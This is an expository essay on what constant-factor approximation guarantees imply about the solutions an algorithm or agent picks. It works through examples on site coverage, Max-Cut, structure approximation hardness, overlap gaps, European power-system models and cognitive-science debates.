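# What constant-factor approximation guarantees do and do not tell us about agent behavior

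## What does a constant-factor approximation guarantee promise?

An approximation algorithm for an optimization problem may miss the best solution, but it comes with a proof of how much worse than the best its result can be. Computer scientists build such algorithms because many useful optimization problems are NP-hard, which means that a fast exact method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found one. "Fast" here means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP-hard problems include choosing where to put clinics when there are many possible locations, and splitting a large network into two parts with as many links as possible between them.

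Constant-factor guarantees also appear in work on agents, meaning systems that choose actions to score well on some objective. For example, a planner that places sensors may come with a proof that it reaches at least 63% of the best possible score. The definitions alone are enough to show that this proof does not imply the planner will act roughly as an optimal planner would, though it is natural to read it that way.

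Harsha and Charikar (2009), in *Limits of Approximation Algorithms*, build an optimization problem out of a few parts. An instance is the particular input. Each instance has a collection of possible choices, a test for which of them are feasible, and an objective, which is a function f that assigns a score to each choice. OPT stands for the highest score that any feasible choice attains. An algorithm has approximation ratio α if, on every instance, it returns a feasible choice S with

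f(S) ≥ α · OPT.

When the goal is to minimize a quantity, the inequality reverses and α is at least 1, so a 2-approximation always returns a solution whose value is at most twice the minimum. A guarantee is constant-factor when α does not get worse as instances grow. Some algorithms have only weaker guarantees. In set cover, for example, where the task is to cover every item with as few sets as possible, the guaranteed ratio of the standard greedy method grows with the logarithm of the number of items.

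Behavior means the choice itself, whether that is the set of sites, the route or, for an agent that acts over time, the policy (the rule that maps its situation to its actions). The guarantee depends on behavior only through f(S), so it treats two choices with equal scores as interchangeable. It is also a lower bound that covers all instances, including any that an adversary might design, so it poorly predicts the score on a particular one. An algorithm with ratio 0.6 can easily beat an algorithm with ratio 0.8 on a given problem. The score comes from whichever objective the algorithm receives, even if that objective is only a stand-in for something the designer cares about more.

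### Twelve people and four sites

Suppose a health service can open two of four candidate sites and wants to serve as many of twelve people as it can. Site A serves people 1–6, B serves 7–12, C serves 1–4 and 7–10, and D serves 5, 6 and 11. A feasible choice is any pair of sites, so there are six to compare, and the objective is the number of people served.

| Sites opened | People served | Share of the optimum | Left out |
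|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 | 100% | nobody |
| C and D | 11 | 92% | 12 |
| A and C | 10 | 83% | 11, 12 |
| B and C | 10 | 83% | 5, 6 |
| B and D | 8 | 67% | 1–4 |
| A and D | 7 | 58% | 7–10, 12 |

The greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the item with the largest immediate gain. Here it opens C first, because C serves eight people while A and B serve six each and D serves three. With C open, A would add only persons 5 and 6, and B would add only 11 and 12. D would add 5, 6 and 11, so greedy opens D and stops with eleven people served.

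That is a good score, but {C, D} has no site in common with the optimal choice, {A, B}. Person 12, whom only B can serve, is not served.

### Why the greedy algorithm reaches 63%

The standard guarantee for greedy selection needs two properties of the objective. Let f assign a score to every set of items. It is monotone if adding an item never lowers the score. It is submodular if gains diminish: for any set S inside a larger set T, and any item x outside T,

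f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {x}) − f(T).

The number of people served has both properties. A new site adds only the people no open site already serves, and that group can only shrink as more sites open. Site D adds three people if no other site is open, one if A is open, and none if A and B are both open.

In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that when f is monotone, submodular and never negative, k greedy picks reach at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the score of the best set of k items. In the proof, O is a best set of k items, so f(O) = OPT. Sᵢ is the greedy set after i picks, and gᵢ = OPT − f(Sᵢ) is the remaining optimality gap.

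1. Adding all of O to Sᵢ would produce a set that contains O. By monotonicity its score is at least OPT, so the addition would raise the score by at least gᵢ.
2. Add the k members of O one at a time. By submodularity, each member raises the score by no more than it would if it were the first addition to Sᵢ. So those k first-addition gains sum to at least gᵢ.
3. If k numbers sum to at least gᵢ, one of them is at least gᵢ/k. Greedy takes the largest gain on offer, so its next pick gains at least gᵢ/k.
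4. The gap therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − 1/k with every pick: gᵢ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/k) · gᵢ.
5. The gap starts at no more than OPT. After k picks it is at most (1 − 1/k)^k · OPT, and the greedy score is at least the rest.

The bound is 75% for k = 2, about 70% for k = 3 and about 65% for k = 10. As k grows, it falls towards 1 − 1/e, roughly 63%, but never below it, so people usually quote the guarantee as 1 − 1/e. The same argument covers greedy runs that continue past k picks. With 2k picks, for example, greedy reaches at least 86% of what the best k items achieve.

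In the four-site example, the gap starts at 12. The argument guarantees a first pick worth at least 6, and greedy finds one worth 8, which leaves a gap of 4. The second pick must then gain at least 2, and D gains 3. The final gap is 1, while the general bound guarantees only a gap of at most 3.

On other instances, greedy does as badly as the guarantee allows. Suppose there are eight people and four sites: W serves 1–4, X serves 5–8, Y serves 1, 2, 5 and 6, and Z serves 3 and 7. The best pair, W and X, serves everyone. W, X and Y tie for greedy's first pick. If greedy picks Y, then W, X and Z tie for the second pick, since each adds two people. If it then picks Z, it serves six of the eight people, exactly 3/4 of the best possible. So no analysis of greedy could prove a guarantee above 3/4 for k = 2.

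Step 3 of the proof requires only that each pick gain at least gᵢ/k, so any procedure whose picks meet this requirement has the same guarantee as the greedy algorithm. In the four-site example, A, B and C all meet it as first picks. After A, the second pick can be B or C; after B, it can be A or C; after C, it can be any of the other three. The proof therefore covers runs that end in four different pairs, and it does not distinguish between them.

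### Which choices a ratio admits

A guarantee with ratio α promises only that the output is a feasible choice that scores at least α · OPT. For two sites, the minimum score under the 3/4 guarantee is nine people. Four of the six pairs meet it, with scores of 12, 11, 10 and 10, while the other two score 8 and 7.

Someone who knows the instance and the ratio can predict some of the service's behavior. It will not open D alongside A or B, and it will serve persons 1–4 and 7–10, because all four admitted pairs serve them. Persons 5, 6, 11 and 12 may or may not be served. These conclusions come from listing and examining the pairs, and the ratio 3/4 alone would support none of them. For a realistic instance with thousands of sites, nobody can write that list.

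A higher ratio narrows the possible choices less than one might expect. A guarantee of 0.9 still allows two pairs, {A, B} and {C, D}, which have no member in common. Only a ratio above 11/12 rules out every pair but the optimal one. Even α = 1 determines the behavior only when the optimum is unique. If several choices tie, an exact optimizer can return any of them.

Solutions that resemble the optimum more closely don't necessarily score higher, either. The two pairs below the floor, {B, D} and {A, D}, each contain one of the two optimal sites, while the runner-up contains neither. A health service that wanted its choice to resemble the best one, perhaps because B is the only site that person 12 can reach, would need a guarantee about the distance between solutions, which a bound on the score doesn't provide.

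### Where the ratios come from

An algorithm has to guarantee a fraction of OPT without computing OPT, which is NP-hard. This is not a problem for the greedy proof, which uses the optimal set only to analyze the algorithm. More commonly, one computes an upper bound on OPT and compares the output with that bound.

Max-Cut is the standard example. The task is to divide a graph's vertices into two sides so that as many edges as possible run between them. Michel Goemans and David Williamson's 1995 algorithm, which Harsha and Charikar present step by step, first solves an easier problem. Instead of a side, each vertex i gets a unit vector vᵢ in a high-dimensional space, and each edge between vertices i and j adds (1 − vᵢ · vⱼ)/2 to the score. Pointing all the vectors on one side of a cut in one direction, and all those on the other side in the opposite direction, gives the same score as the cut,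 so the best vector score is at least the best cut. This vector problem is a semidefinite program, which computers can solve efficiently to any desired precision.

The algorithm then picks a random plane through the origin (a hyperplane, in high dimensions) and splits the vertices by which side their vectors fall on, so the cut depends on the plane. If the angle between the vectors at the two ends of an edge is θ, the plane separates them with probability θ/π, and the edge contributed (1 − cos θ)/2 to the vector score. The probability is always at least about 0.878 times that contribution. Summing over all edges shows that the expected number of cut edges is at least 0.878 times the vector score, and hence at least 0.878 times OPT.

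Hardness results address whether another algorithm could guarantee more, and most of them follow one pattern. A researcher finds a fast way to translate an NP-hard yes-or-no question into an instance of the optimization problem, so that the optimum is at least c if the answer is "yes" and at most some smaller number s if the answer is "no". A fast algorithm with a ratio above s/c would return a score above s whenever the answer is "yes". No solution scores above s when the answer is "no", so the algorithm's score would answer the original question. If P ≠ NP, meaning that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, then no such approximation algorithm exists.

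Uriel Feige carried this out for coverage in 1998. In his construction, either some k sets cover every item or no k sets cover much more than a 1 − 1/e share of them. Guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 1 − 1/e is therefore NP-hard. Since coverage is a special case of monotone submodular maximization, no fast algorithm can improve on greedy's 63% there either. The 3/4 figure for two sites does not contradict this, because a computer can try every set of size k when k is a small fixed number. The threshold matters only where k grows with the instance.

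For Max-Cut, the matching result took much longer. Leaving OpenAI's results aside, Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026), in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*, report that the best NP-hardness result covers ratios above 16/17 (about 0.941). That left room for a better algorithm with a ratio between 0.878 and 0.941. The reason to think none existed was a conjecture Subhash Khot made in 2002.

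A unique game consists of a graph and a fixed list of labels. Each edge has a rule that pairs the labels one to one, so each label at one end allows exactly one label at the other. The value of the game is the largest fraction of edges that any labeling can satisfy. Max-Cut is a unique game with two labels, in which every edge requires its ends to have different labels. If some labeling satisfies every edge, it is easy to find by guessing the label of one vertex and following the edges, which determine the rest. Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is that the problem becomes hard once a few edges may fail. In the form that Fei and colleagues give, for every ε > 0 there is a number of labels for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games of value at least 1 − ε from games of value at most ε. In 2007 Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that if the conjecture is true, the Goemans–Williamson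 ratio is the best possible for Max-Cut.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased internal model. Fortnow (2026) reported in *Open No More* that they included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, formalized in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The catalogue *OpenAI Math* (2026) also lists a second manuscript, which proves from older hardness results, without using unique games, that approximating Max-Cut within any fixed factor above the Goemans–Williamson constant is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore guarantee a ratio of about 0.878 for Max-Cut, and none can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP.

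Prasad Raghavendra showed in 2008 that, if the conjecture held, one basic semidefinite program would determine the best ratio for every problem of maximizing the number of satisfied constraints, where each constraint involves only a few variables. Now that the conjecture has been proved, this result depends only on the assumption that P ≠ NP. The exact value of the best ratio can still be hard to find. Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT*, study the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a logical formula as possible, with clauses of any length. They show that no fast algorithm can guarantee 0.8734, while the best rigorously verified one guarantees 0.7968.

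All of these ceilings assume that P ≠ NP, which was still an open question on December 3, 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) reviewed it. In the post, Lance Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could hold while practical solvers and neural networks do perfectly well on the problems people care about. A threshold limits what an algorithm can guarantee across all instances, but a system may well beat it on every instance it is given.

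*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), from Computational Complexity, describes an OpenAI algorithm that disproved a related assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, in October. The hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT requires time 2^(cn) for some c > 0, where n is the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula is satisfiable when each clause has three literals, each a variable or its negation. The new running time is still far above polynomial, so thresholds that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected. Hardness results that assumed the stronger hypothesis are no longer established, though they may still be true.

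The hardness argument depends only on the score of an algorithm's output, so its threshold limits scores and does not determine which solution the algorithm returns. The optimization version of 3-SAT is an example. If every clause has exactly three literals and each variable is set by a coin flip, a clause fails only when all three of its literals are false, which has probability 1/8, so the expected share of satisfied clauses is 7/8. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard. Coin flipping therefore achieves, in expectation, the best ratio available in polynomial time, even though it ignores the formula and two runs typically disagree on about half the variables. A sophisticated solver that returns the better of its own answer and a coin-flip assignment has the same 7/8 guarantee. Someone who knew only the ratio could not tell this solver from coin flipping,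 even though the solver may find the true optimum on nearly every formula people give it.

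## How far can a near-optimal solution lie from every optimal one?

In the four-site example, the second-best pair of sites had no site in common with the best pair. To find out how bad this can get, we need a measure of how different two solutions are. *Approximating Solution Structure* (van Rooij, Hamilton and colleagues, 2007) adds a distance function d to the optimization problem. An algorithm then achieves "structure approximation" within h if, on every instance of size n, its output lies within distance h(n) of the nearest optimal solution. In the paper, "value approximation" means the more familiar goal of getting close to the optimal score.

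Most results use the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions where two strings differ. If each site has one position, with 1 for sites in the set and 0 for the rest, {A, B} is 1100 and {C, D} is 0011, so their Hamming distance is 4, the largest possible.

For some tasks, people want a solution with the right structure. *Hamming Approximation of NP Witnesses* (Sheldon and Young, 2018; first published in 2013) gives the example of reconstructing the inside of an object from x-ray images taken at many angles. A reconstruction may reproduce the images almost perfectly and still have a very different interior from the real object. A doctor would rather have one whose interior is mostly right, even if it matches the images less well.

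### Neither kind of closeness implies the other

A solution can be one change away from optimal and have the worst possible score. Nizamee (2014), in *The intrinsic hardness of structure approximation*, gives a logical formula with the clauses (x₁ ∨ y), (x₂ ∨ y), …, (xₘ ∨ y), where ∨ means "or". Setting y to true and every x to false satisfies all m clauses, but then changing only y to false leaves all of them unsatisfied.

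The reverse can also happen in the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose the items with the largest total profit without exceeding a weight limit. An example adapted from Nizamee's has ten pairs of items, aᵢ and bᵢ, with i running from 1 to 10. Both items in pair i weigh 2^i, and the limit is 2,047. The profit is 2^(10+i) for aᵢ and 2^(10+i) + 1 for bᵢ.

Every item therefore earns 1,024 per unit of weight, and each b item earns 1 extra. The weights are all even, so no feasible selection can weigh more than 2,046. Leaving even two of those units unused lowers profit by 2,048, while the b items add at most 10 extra in total. Taking all ten b items is the only optimal solution, with a profit of 2,095,114. Taking all ten a items earns 2,095,104, or 99.9995% of the optimum, but differs from the optimal solution in all twenty positions.

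Standard knapsack algorithms can easily return the a items. They reach any desired ratio below 1 by rounding profits down and solving the rounded problem exactly. If the algorithm rounds down to multiples of 1,024, aᵢ and bᵢ have the same rounded profit. It still guarantees more than 99.5% of the optimal profit, because rounding removes less than 1,024 from the profit of each of the ten items in the best solution.

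In some problems, a solution close to an optimal one must also have a score close to the optimum. For example, a clique is a group of vertices in a graph that are all connected to each other, and its score is its size. If a clique and a largest clique differ only in whether they include each of h vertices, their sizes differ by at most h. But two cliques of nearly the same size may have no vertex in common, so a good score doesn't imply a similar solution without further conditions on the objective.

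### How many positions can a fast algorithm get right?

For an NP-hard problem, no fast algorithm can always come within a fixed number of positions of an optimal solution unless P = NP. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010) state the general argument in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*. Suppose, for example, that a fast algorithm always came within three positions. Roughly n³/6 strings differ from its output in exactly three positions, and fewer differ in one or two. A computer could score the output and all of these strings in polynomial time and keep the best, solving the problem exactly.

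A padding argument, which Nizamee also sets out, gives a stronger result. We join m copies of a satisfiable formula, each with its own variables, into one large formula. If an algorithm's output differs from a satisfying assignment in fewer than m positions, at least one copy contains no errors, and we can find it by checking each copy. With enough copies, this rules out getting within n^(1−δ) positions of a satisfying assignment for any fixed δ > 0, where n is the number of variables in the large formula.

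Neither argument rules out an algorithm that always gets 99% of the positions right, since 1% of n exceeds n^(1−δ) for large n. Work on NP witnesses does rule it out. A witness is a string that makes a "yes" answer easy to check, such as a satisfying assignment for a formula. A random string agrees with any given witness on about half of its n positions, so an algorithm is informative only if it gets noticeably more than n/2 positions right.

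In 1999 Ravi Kumar and D. Sivakumar showed that, if P ≠ NP, every NP-complete problem (an NP-hard problem whose solutions are easy to check) has some form of witness for which no efficient algorithm can always find a string that matches a witness on slightly more than half of its positions. They wrote the usual witness in an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a decoder can recover a message from a corrupted copy. Given a string that matches the coded witness on slightly more than half of its positions, the decoder produces a short list of candidates that includes the true one. Each candidate is easy to check, so an efficient algorithm for finding such a string would also give an efficient way to find the witness. Their result rules out efficiently finding a string that differs from a witness of length n in at most n/2 − n^(4/5+δ) positions, for some δ > 0.

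In 2000 Uriel Feige, Michael Langberg and Kobbi Nissim extended the result from solutions written in error-correcting codes to natural witnesses, such as the list of truth values for a formula or the list of vertices in a clique. They built formulas whose variables included a coded witness, and copied the coded variables until these greatly outnumbered the others. Their threshold was n/2 − n^(1−δ) for a small fixed δ.

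### Copying one variable

Sheldon and Young found a simpler proof of a stronger result, which works by contradiction and uses no codes. They show that if P ≠ NP, then for every ε > 0, no fast algorithm given a satisfiable 3-SAT formula with n variables can always find an assignment that differs from a satisfying one in at most n/2 − n^ε positions.

1. Take a satisfiable formula with n variables and choose one of them, z. Add N = n^(1/ε) new variables, along with clauses that force each new variable to equal z. Any satisfying assignment now gives z and all its copies the same value.
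2. Run the algorithm on the enlarged formula, which has n + N variables. Its output agrees with some satisfying assignment on at least (n + N)/2 + (n + N)^ε positions.
3. Since N^ε = n, this is more than N/2 + n positions. At most n of the agreements can be on the original variables, so more than N/2 of them are on the copies.
4. The majority value among the copies is therefore the value of z in that satisfying assignment. Fix z at this value, simplify the formula, and repeat for the next variable.

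After n rounds, every variable has a value, and this assignment satisfies the original formula exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Checking the assignment therefore decides 3-SAT in polynomial time, so P = NP.

For example, if n = 100 and ε = 1/2, there are 10,000 copies and 10,100 variables in all. The supposed algorithm gets at least 5,151 of them right, or 51%. Even if these include all 100 original variables, the other 5,051 are copies, which is a majority of the copies. An algorithm that always got 51% of the positions right could therefore be used to find an entirely correct solution.

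Coin flipping comes close to this limit. When ε is below 1/2, the margin n^ε is smaller than the usual random variation in the number of heads, which is about √n. So a random string differs from a given witness in at most n/2 − n^ε positions with probability just under 1/2. Sheldon and Young show that if a fast randomized algorithm could get this close to a witness on every instance with probability 1/2 + 1/n^c, for any constant c, then fast randomized algorithms could solve every NP-complete problem.

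They also construct a problem for which no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee even half the positions unless P = NP. More precisely, for some constant α > 0, no such algorithm can always come within n/2 + √(αn log n) positions of a witness. If one could, each run would eliminate the small but useful share of candidates that lie further than that from its output. The remaining candidates could then be renumbered and the algorithm run again on a new problem about them. After polynomially many rounds, few enough candidates would remain to check directly. Random guessing does come this close with high probability, but not always.

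The copying construction also shows that an assignment can score close to the optimum and still differ from every optimal assignment in almost every variable. Suppose a satisfiable formula has 100 variables and 430 clauses, and the variable z is true in every satisfying assignment. Adding 10,000 copies of z, with two clauses for each copy, brings the total to 20,430 clauses. Setting every variable to false satisfies all the new clauses, so it satisfies at least 20,000 of the 20,430, or about 97.9% of the optimum. But it gets z and every copy wrong, so it differs from every satisfying assignment in more than 99% of the variables.

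These formulas are artificial. Almost all of their variables repeat a single hard decision, so an algorithm that gets this decision wrong gets nearly every variable wrong. The theorem shows that no fast algorithm has a useful guarantee of structural closeness for all instances, so any claim of such closeness has to depend on something about the instances. It doesn't show that algorithms do as badly on formulas from practical applications.

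### Where some structure survives

For vertex cover, a fast algorithm reveals part of an optimal solution. The problem is to choose as few vertices as possible so that every edge has at least one chosen end. The linear-programming version, which a computer can solve quickly, gives each vertex a value of at least 0 and minimizes the total, subject to the values at the two ends of each edge summing to at least 1. George Nemhauser and Leslie Trotter proved that the solutions at the corners of the feasible region use only the values 0, 1/2 and 1. They also proved that, for any optimal solution with these values, some minimum cover contains every vertex with value 1 and no vertex with value 0.

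The algorithm outputs the set S of all vertices with values above 0. This set covers every edge and contains the minimum cover C that Nemhauser and Trotter's theorem describes. Each vertex in S has a value of at least 1/2, so the total is at least |S|/2, and the size of C is at least that total. So S is at most twice as large as C, and the two differ in at most |S|/2 positions, which is at most n/2.

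For example, suppose a graph consists of a hub connected to ten outer vertices, plus a separate triangle. The linear program gives 1 to the hub, 0 to the outer vertices and 1/2 to each corner of the triangle. The algorithm outputs the hub and the whole triangle, while a minimum cover is the hub and two corners, so the algorithm gets 13 of the 14 positions right. But if every value is 1/2, it outputs all the vertices. Because of such cases, the algorithm is consistent with Sheldon and Young's proof that no fast algorithm for vertex cover can guarantee a distance of at most n/2 − n^ε from an optimal solution either.

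Being within distance n/2 of an optimal solution can be a very weak guarantee. In Max-Cut, swapping the two sides of a cut leaves the score unchanged, so the mirror image of an optimal cut is also optimal. Any cut, written as a string with one bit per vertex, differs from one of these two in at most n/2 positions. Putting every vertex on the same side therefore satisfies the guarantee while cutting no edges. Nizamee reports that van Rooij, Hamilton and their coauthors called this "structure approximation by dumb luck".

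The distance also depends on how we write the solutions down. Kolokolova and Nizamee (2014), in *Approximating solution structure of the Weighted Sentence Alignment problem*, study the machine translation task of dividing a sentence into phrases and matching each phrase with a word in another sentence. We can record an answer as a table with a row for each word of one sentence and a column for each word of the other, with a 1 wherever two words belong together. If the second sentence has 100 words, each row has one 1 and 99 zeros, so a table of all zeros agrees with the correct answer in 99% of cells even though it matches nothing.

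Kolokolova and Nizamee instead record only where the phrase boundaries fall. With this encoding, getting more than n/2 + n^ε positions right is NP-hard. When both sentences must be divided into phrases, they prove hardness only for agreement above 2n/3 + n^ε. Changing the distance function can matter as much as changing the encoding. The strings 01010101 and 10101010 differ in all eight positions, but their edit distance is only 2, because deleting the first 0 and adding a 0 at the end turns the first string into the second. A claim that an algorithm gets "most of" a solution right is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the encoding and the distance function.

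### Gaps between near-optimal solutions

Random instances are a better test of whether large distances are common, since nobody designs them to be difficult. *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) begins with a club of N members in which each pair is acquainted with probability 1/2. The largest group in which everyone knows each other typically has about 2 log₂ N members, or roughly 40 in a club of a million. A simple algorithm finds a group about half that size. Richard Karp asked for a better fast algorithm in 1976, and Gamarnik described the problem as still open in 2021.

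Many random problems with a gap like this have the overlap gap property, which means that any two solutions above a certain score are either very similar or very different. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) covers independent sets, which are groups of vertices with no edges between them, in sparse random graphs. The threshold here is 1/2 + 1/(2√2), or about 85%, of the largest possible size. Any two independent sets above it differ in either at most ν₁n vertices or at least ν₂n, where n is the number of vertices in the graph and ν₁ and ν₂ are constants with ν₁ < ν₂.

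If an algorithm reached 90% of the optimum on such a graph, we could infer that its output was either close to a given optimal set or far from it, but we could not tell which from the score alone.

The gap also limits what algorithms can do. An algorithm is stable if a small change in its input changes its output only slightly. We can turn one random graph into an entirely new one by redrawing its edges a few at a time. A stable algorithm's outputs for the first and last graphs are typically far apart, but its output changes only slightly at each step, so at some point it must be at an intermediate distance from the first output. A stronger version of the overlap gap property, which covers the whole sequence of graphs, rules out any pair of near-optimal solutions at that distance. The algorithm must therefore fall below the threshold for at least one graph in the sequence. Later work, which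 considers many solutions at once, lowers the limit for local algorithms (those that decide on each vertex by looking only at its surroundings) to half of the optimum, which they can reach.

Even if we know that an algorithm's solution is optimal, we may know little about which solution it is. In random K-SAT, each clause contains K randomly chosen variables, some of them negated, and the assignments that satisfy every clause are all equally optimal. For large K, satisfying assignments exist up to about 2^K log 2 clauses per variable, but the known algorithms stop finding them at about (2^K/K) log K. Near this lower density, almost all the satisfying assignments split into clusters. Within a cluster, one can move between assignments by changing only a few variables at a time, but assignments in different clusters differ in a constant fraction of all the variables. Gamarnik warns against concluding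 too much about algorithms from this clustering, because an algorithm may find one of the rare assignments outside the clusters.

Easy optimization problems can have an overlap gap, so a gap doesn't by itself show that a problem is hard. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (2024) shows this for finding the shortest path between two points in random graphs, where two nearly shortest routes share either almost all of their path or almost none of it. The gap describes how the good solutions are arranged, and it can make behavior hard to predict even when finding the best solution is easy.

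### Near-optimal power systems for Europe

Near-optimal solutions can also be spread out with no gaps between them. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (Neumann and Brown, 2019) measures this spread in a model of European electricity supply that divides Europe into 100 regions and the year into two-hour periods. The model finds the amounts of wind, solar, storage and transmission capacity that minimize total annual cost. For a system with no greenhouse gas emissions, the minimum is €246 billion a year. Offshore wind supplies 55% of the electricity in this solution, onshore wind 24% and solar 16%.

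To see what else was possible, Neumann and Brown turned the cost objective into a constraint, requiring cost to be at most (1 + ε) times the minimum, for eight values of ε from 0.5% to 10%. Within each limit, they found the smallest and largest possible amounts of each technology. They repeated this for different emission targets and, for a smaller set of cost limits, country by country. This produced 1,968 near-optimal systems.

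A cost increase of 0.5%, or about €1.2 billion a year, already allowed a large range of investments. At 10%, few technologies appeared essential: some hydrogen storage, some reinforcement of the transmission network, and either offshore or onshore wind. Offshore wind is therefore replaceable at this cost, even though it supplies more than half of the electricity in the cheapest system. Solar panels and batteries are not essential either.

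The near-optimal solutions of this linear program form a convex set, so any weighted average of two of them is also near-optimal. A planner can therefore move gradually from one design to a very different one without exceeding the cost limit. For any single technology, every total between its minimum and maximum is achievable, although not in every combination with the other technologies.

The method makes explicit some predictions about behavior that a cost guarantee only implies. If the smallest possible amount of hydrogen storage within the cost limit is above zero, every system within that limit includes some, whichever algorithm designs it. For the four sites, listing all the pairs could give this kind of conclusion. For a linear program, two optimizations per question are enough, though each took several hours on average in this study. The answers hold only for this model and its cost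 assumptions, and the model leaves out things people care about, such as public opposition to wind turbines. Neumann and Brown see these omissions as a reason to show policymakers many designs, since one that costs slightly more may be much easier to build.

### Does the mind approximate the optimum?

Cognitive scientists often explain a mental ability by naming a function that the mind computes, and many of the functions they propose are NP-hard. In Paul Thagard's theory of coherence, for example, a person has a network of beliefs. Some pairs belong together, so the person should accept both or reject both. Other pairs conflict, so the person should accept only one. In this theory, people choose the set of beliefs that satisfies the most of these constraints. No brain could do this exactly for large networks, so Thagard and others suggest that people use heuristics or approximation algorithms.

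Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham object that the proposed heuristic does not explain the behavior that the theory describes. If the theory says that people compute f, and the heuristic computes a different function, then the two predict different outputs for some inputs. On those inputs, experimental evidence for one is evidence against the other.

The heuristic's outputs may rarely differ from optimal ones. The paper argues that they must still differ on infinitely many inputs. If there were only finitely many exceptions, one could store the correct answers for them in a table and use the heuristic for everything else, which would be a fast exact algorithm for an NP-hard problem. This argument is correct, but infinitely many exceptions can still be a tiny share of all inputs, and people may never encounter one.

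Another reply is that the heuristic's answer may always be close to the right one. The authors use the argument about checking nearby strings to show that no fast algorithm can always come within a fixed number of beliefs of the most coherent set. But defenders of approximation may mean that the answer's score is close to the best possible, and for coherence they would have a point. If every pair of beliefs conflicts, Thagard's problem is Max-Cut, and Goemans and Williamson's method also works when some pairs belong together. A fast algorithm can therefore satisfy, in expectation, at least 0.878 times the largest possible number of constraints.

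This defends the claim that people could be nearly coherent, but it does little to predict what they believe. Two people could both satisfy 90% of the achievable constraints and disagree about most of the beliefs in the network. Unless the theory fixes some beliefs in advance, a person who accepts everything the most coherent person rejects, and rejects the rest, satisfies exactly as many constraints.

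For other theories, approximating the score is no easier. Bayesian models often assume that people find the most probable explanation of what they observe. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, a 2011 letter by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, points out that finding an explanation with close to the highest probability is also NP-hard. It is even NP-hard to find one whose probability is at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1. Researchers often find that approximate methods run quickly and give good answers, but the letter attributes this to the inputs the researchers use. Unless P = NP, no fast method can give good answers for every input that the theory covers.

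Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, who defend rational explanations of behavior, argue that people needn't perform the calculations in these theories, just as a bird needn't know aerodynamics to fly. In their view, people behave as if they were calculating the optimum because evolution and learning have given them methods that work well. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, reply that the difficulty lies in the relation between inputs and outputs, regardless of how people get from one to the other. If people always produced the optimal response quickly, the process they used would be a fast method for an NP-hard problem. Evolution could not have stored all the answers in advance either, because people handle an unlimited variety of new situations.

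That reply counters the claim that people match the optimum everywhere. Chater and Oaksford also say that behavior only approximates rational standards. The 2014 paper distinguishes three kinds of approximation they could mean, which are a similar response, a similar score, or a high probability of giving exactly the right response. It argues that each is impossible for many NP-hard functions, and that anyone who relies on one should prove that it is achievable for the function in question. This seems a fair request, though only a similar response or a high probability of the right one would tell us much about what a person will do.

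Others drop the claim that people compute the optimum. In Gerd Gigerenzer's theory, the mind has a toolbox of simple heuristics suited to different situations. In resource-rational theories, people make the best use of limited time and computing power, often by using heuristics. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that this moves the problem to evolution, which must then find a good set of heuristics, and they prove that this search is intractable too. Their proof rules out a process that succeeds for every possible environment, but evolution only had to find heuristics that work in the environments that actually occurred. An appeal to evolution could therefore still be right, though the result shows that it is incomplete.

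The two sides come closest to agreeing on which inputs matter. Kwisthout and colleagues note that finding the most probable explanation becomes tractable when the network of causes and effects has bounded treewidth, meaning that its pattern of connections is simple enough. If everyday situations have this form, people could compute the optimum exactly in them. The 2014 paper accepts "as if" explanations of this kind, in which nobody could tell such a person apart, within the normal range of inputs, from one who computes the full, intractable function. Outside that range, the person's responses must differ from the optimal ones on infinitely many inputs, and the theory no longer predicts what those responses will be.

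## Why does the ratio depend on where zero is placed?

Suppose the health service in the four-site example already serves 100 other people, and we add them to every score. The six pairs of sites now score from 107 to 112 instead of from 7 to 12. Their ranking and the differences between them stay the same, so nobody has a new reason to prefer one pair to another. But the worst pair, {A, D}, rises from 7/12 of the optimum (about 58%) to 107/112 (about 96%).

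Adding c to every score turns the ratio f(S)/OPT into (f(S) + c)/(OPT + c), which approaches 1 as c grows, however bad S is. Subtracting a constant lowers the ratio, and subtracting 7 from every original score gives the worst pair a ratio of 0. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ratio, because the number cancels.

Adding 100 to every score can make a guarantee empty. Three quarters of 112 is 84, and every pair scores more than that, so a ratio of 3/4 on the new scores rules out no pair. The greedy algorithm still has a stronger guarantee, because its proof bounds the optimality gap, which the addition doesn't change. The gap starts at the difference between OPT and the score of the empty set, so the proof shows that greedy achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the largest possible gain over opening no sites, or 3/4 of it for two sites. The largest gain is 12 with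 or without the extra 100 people, so greedy must gain at least 9.

### Which objectives have a natural zero?

Theories of rational choice often describe an agent's preferences with a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, we can give each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. The preferences don't determine the unit or the zero, because if u describes them, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b.

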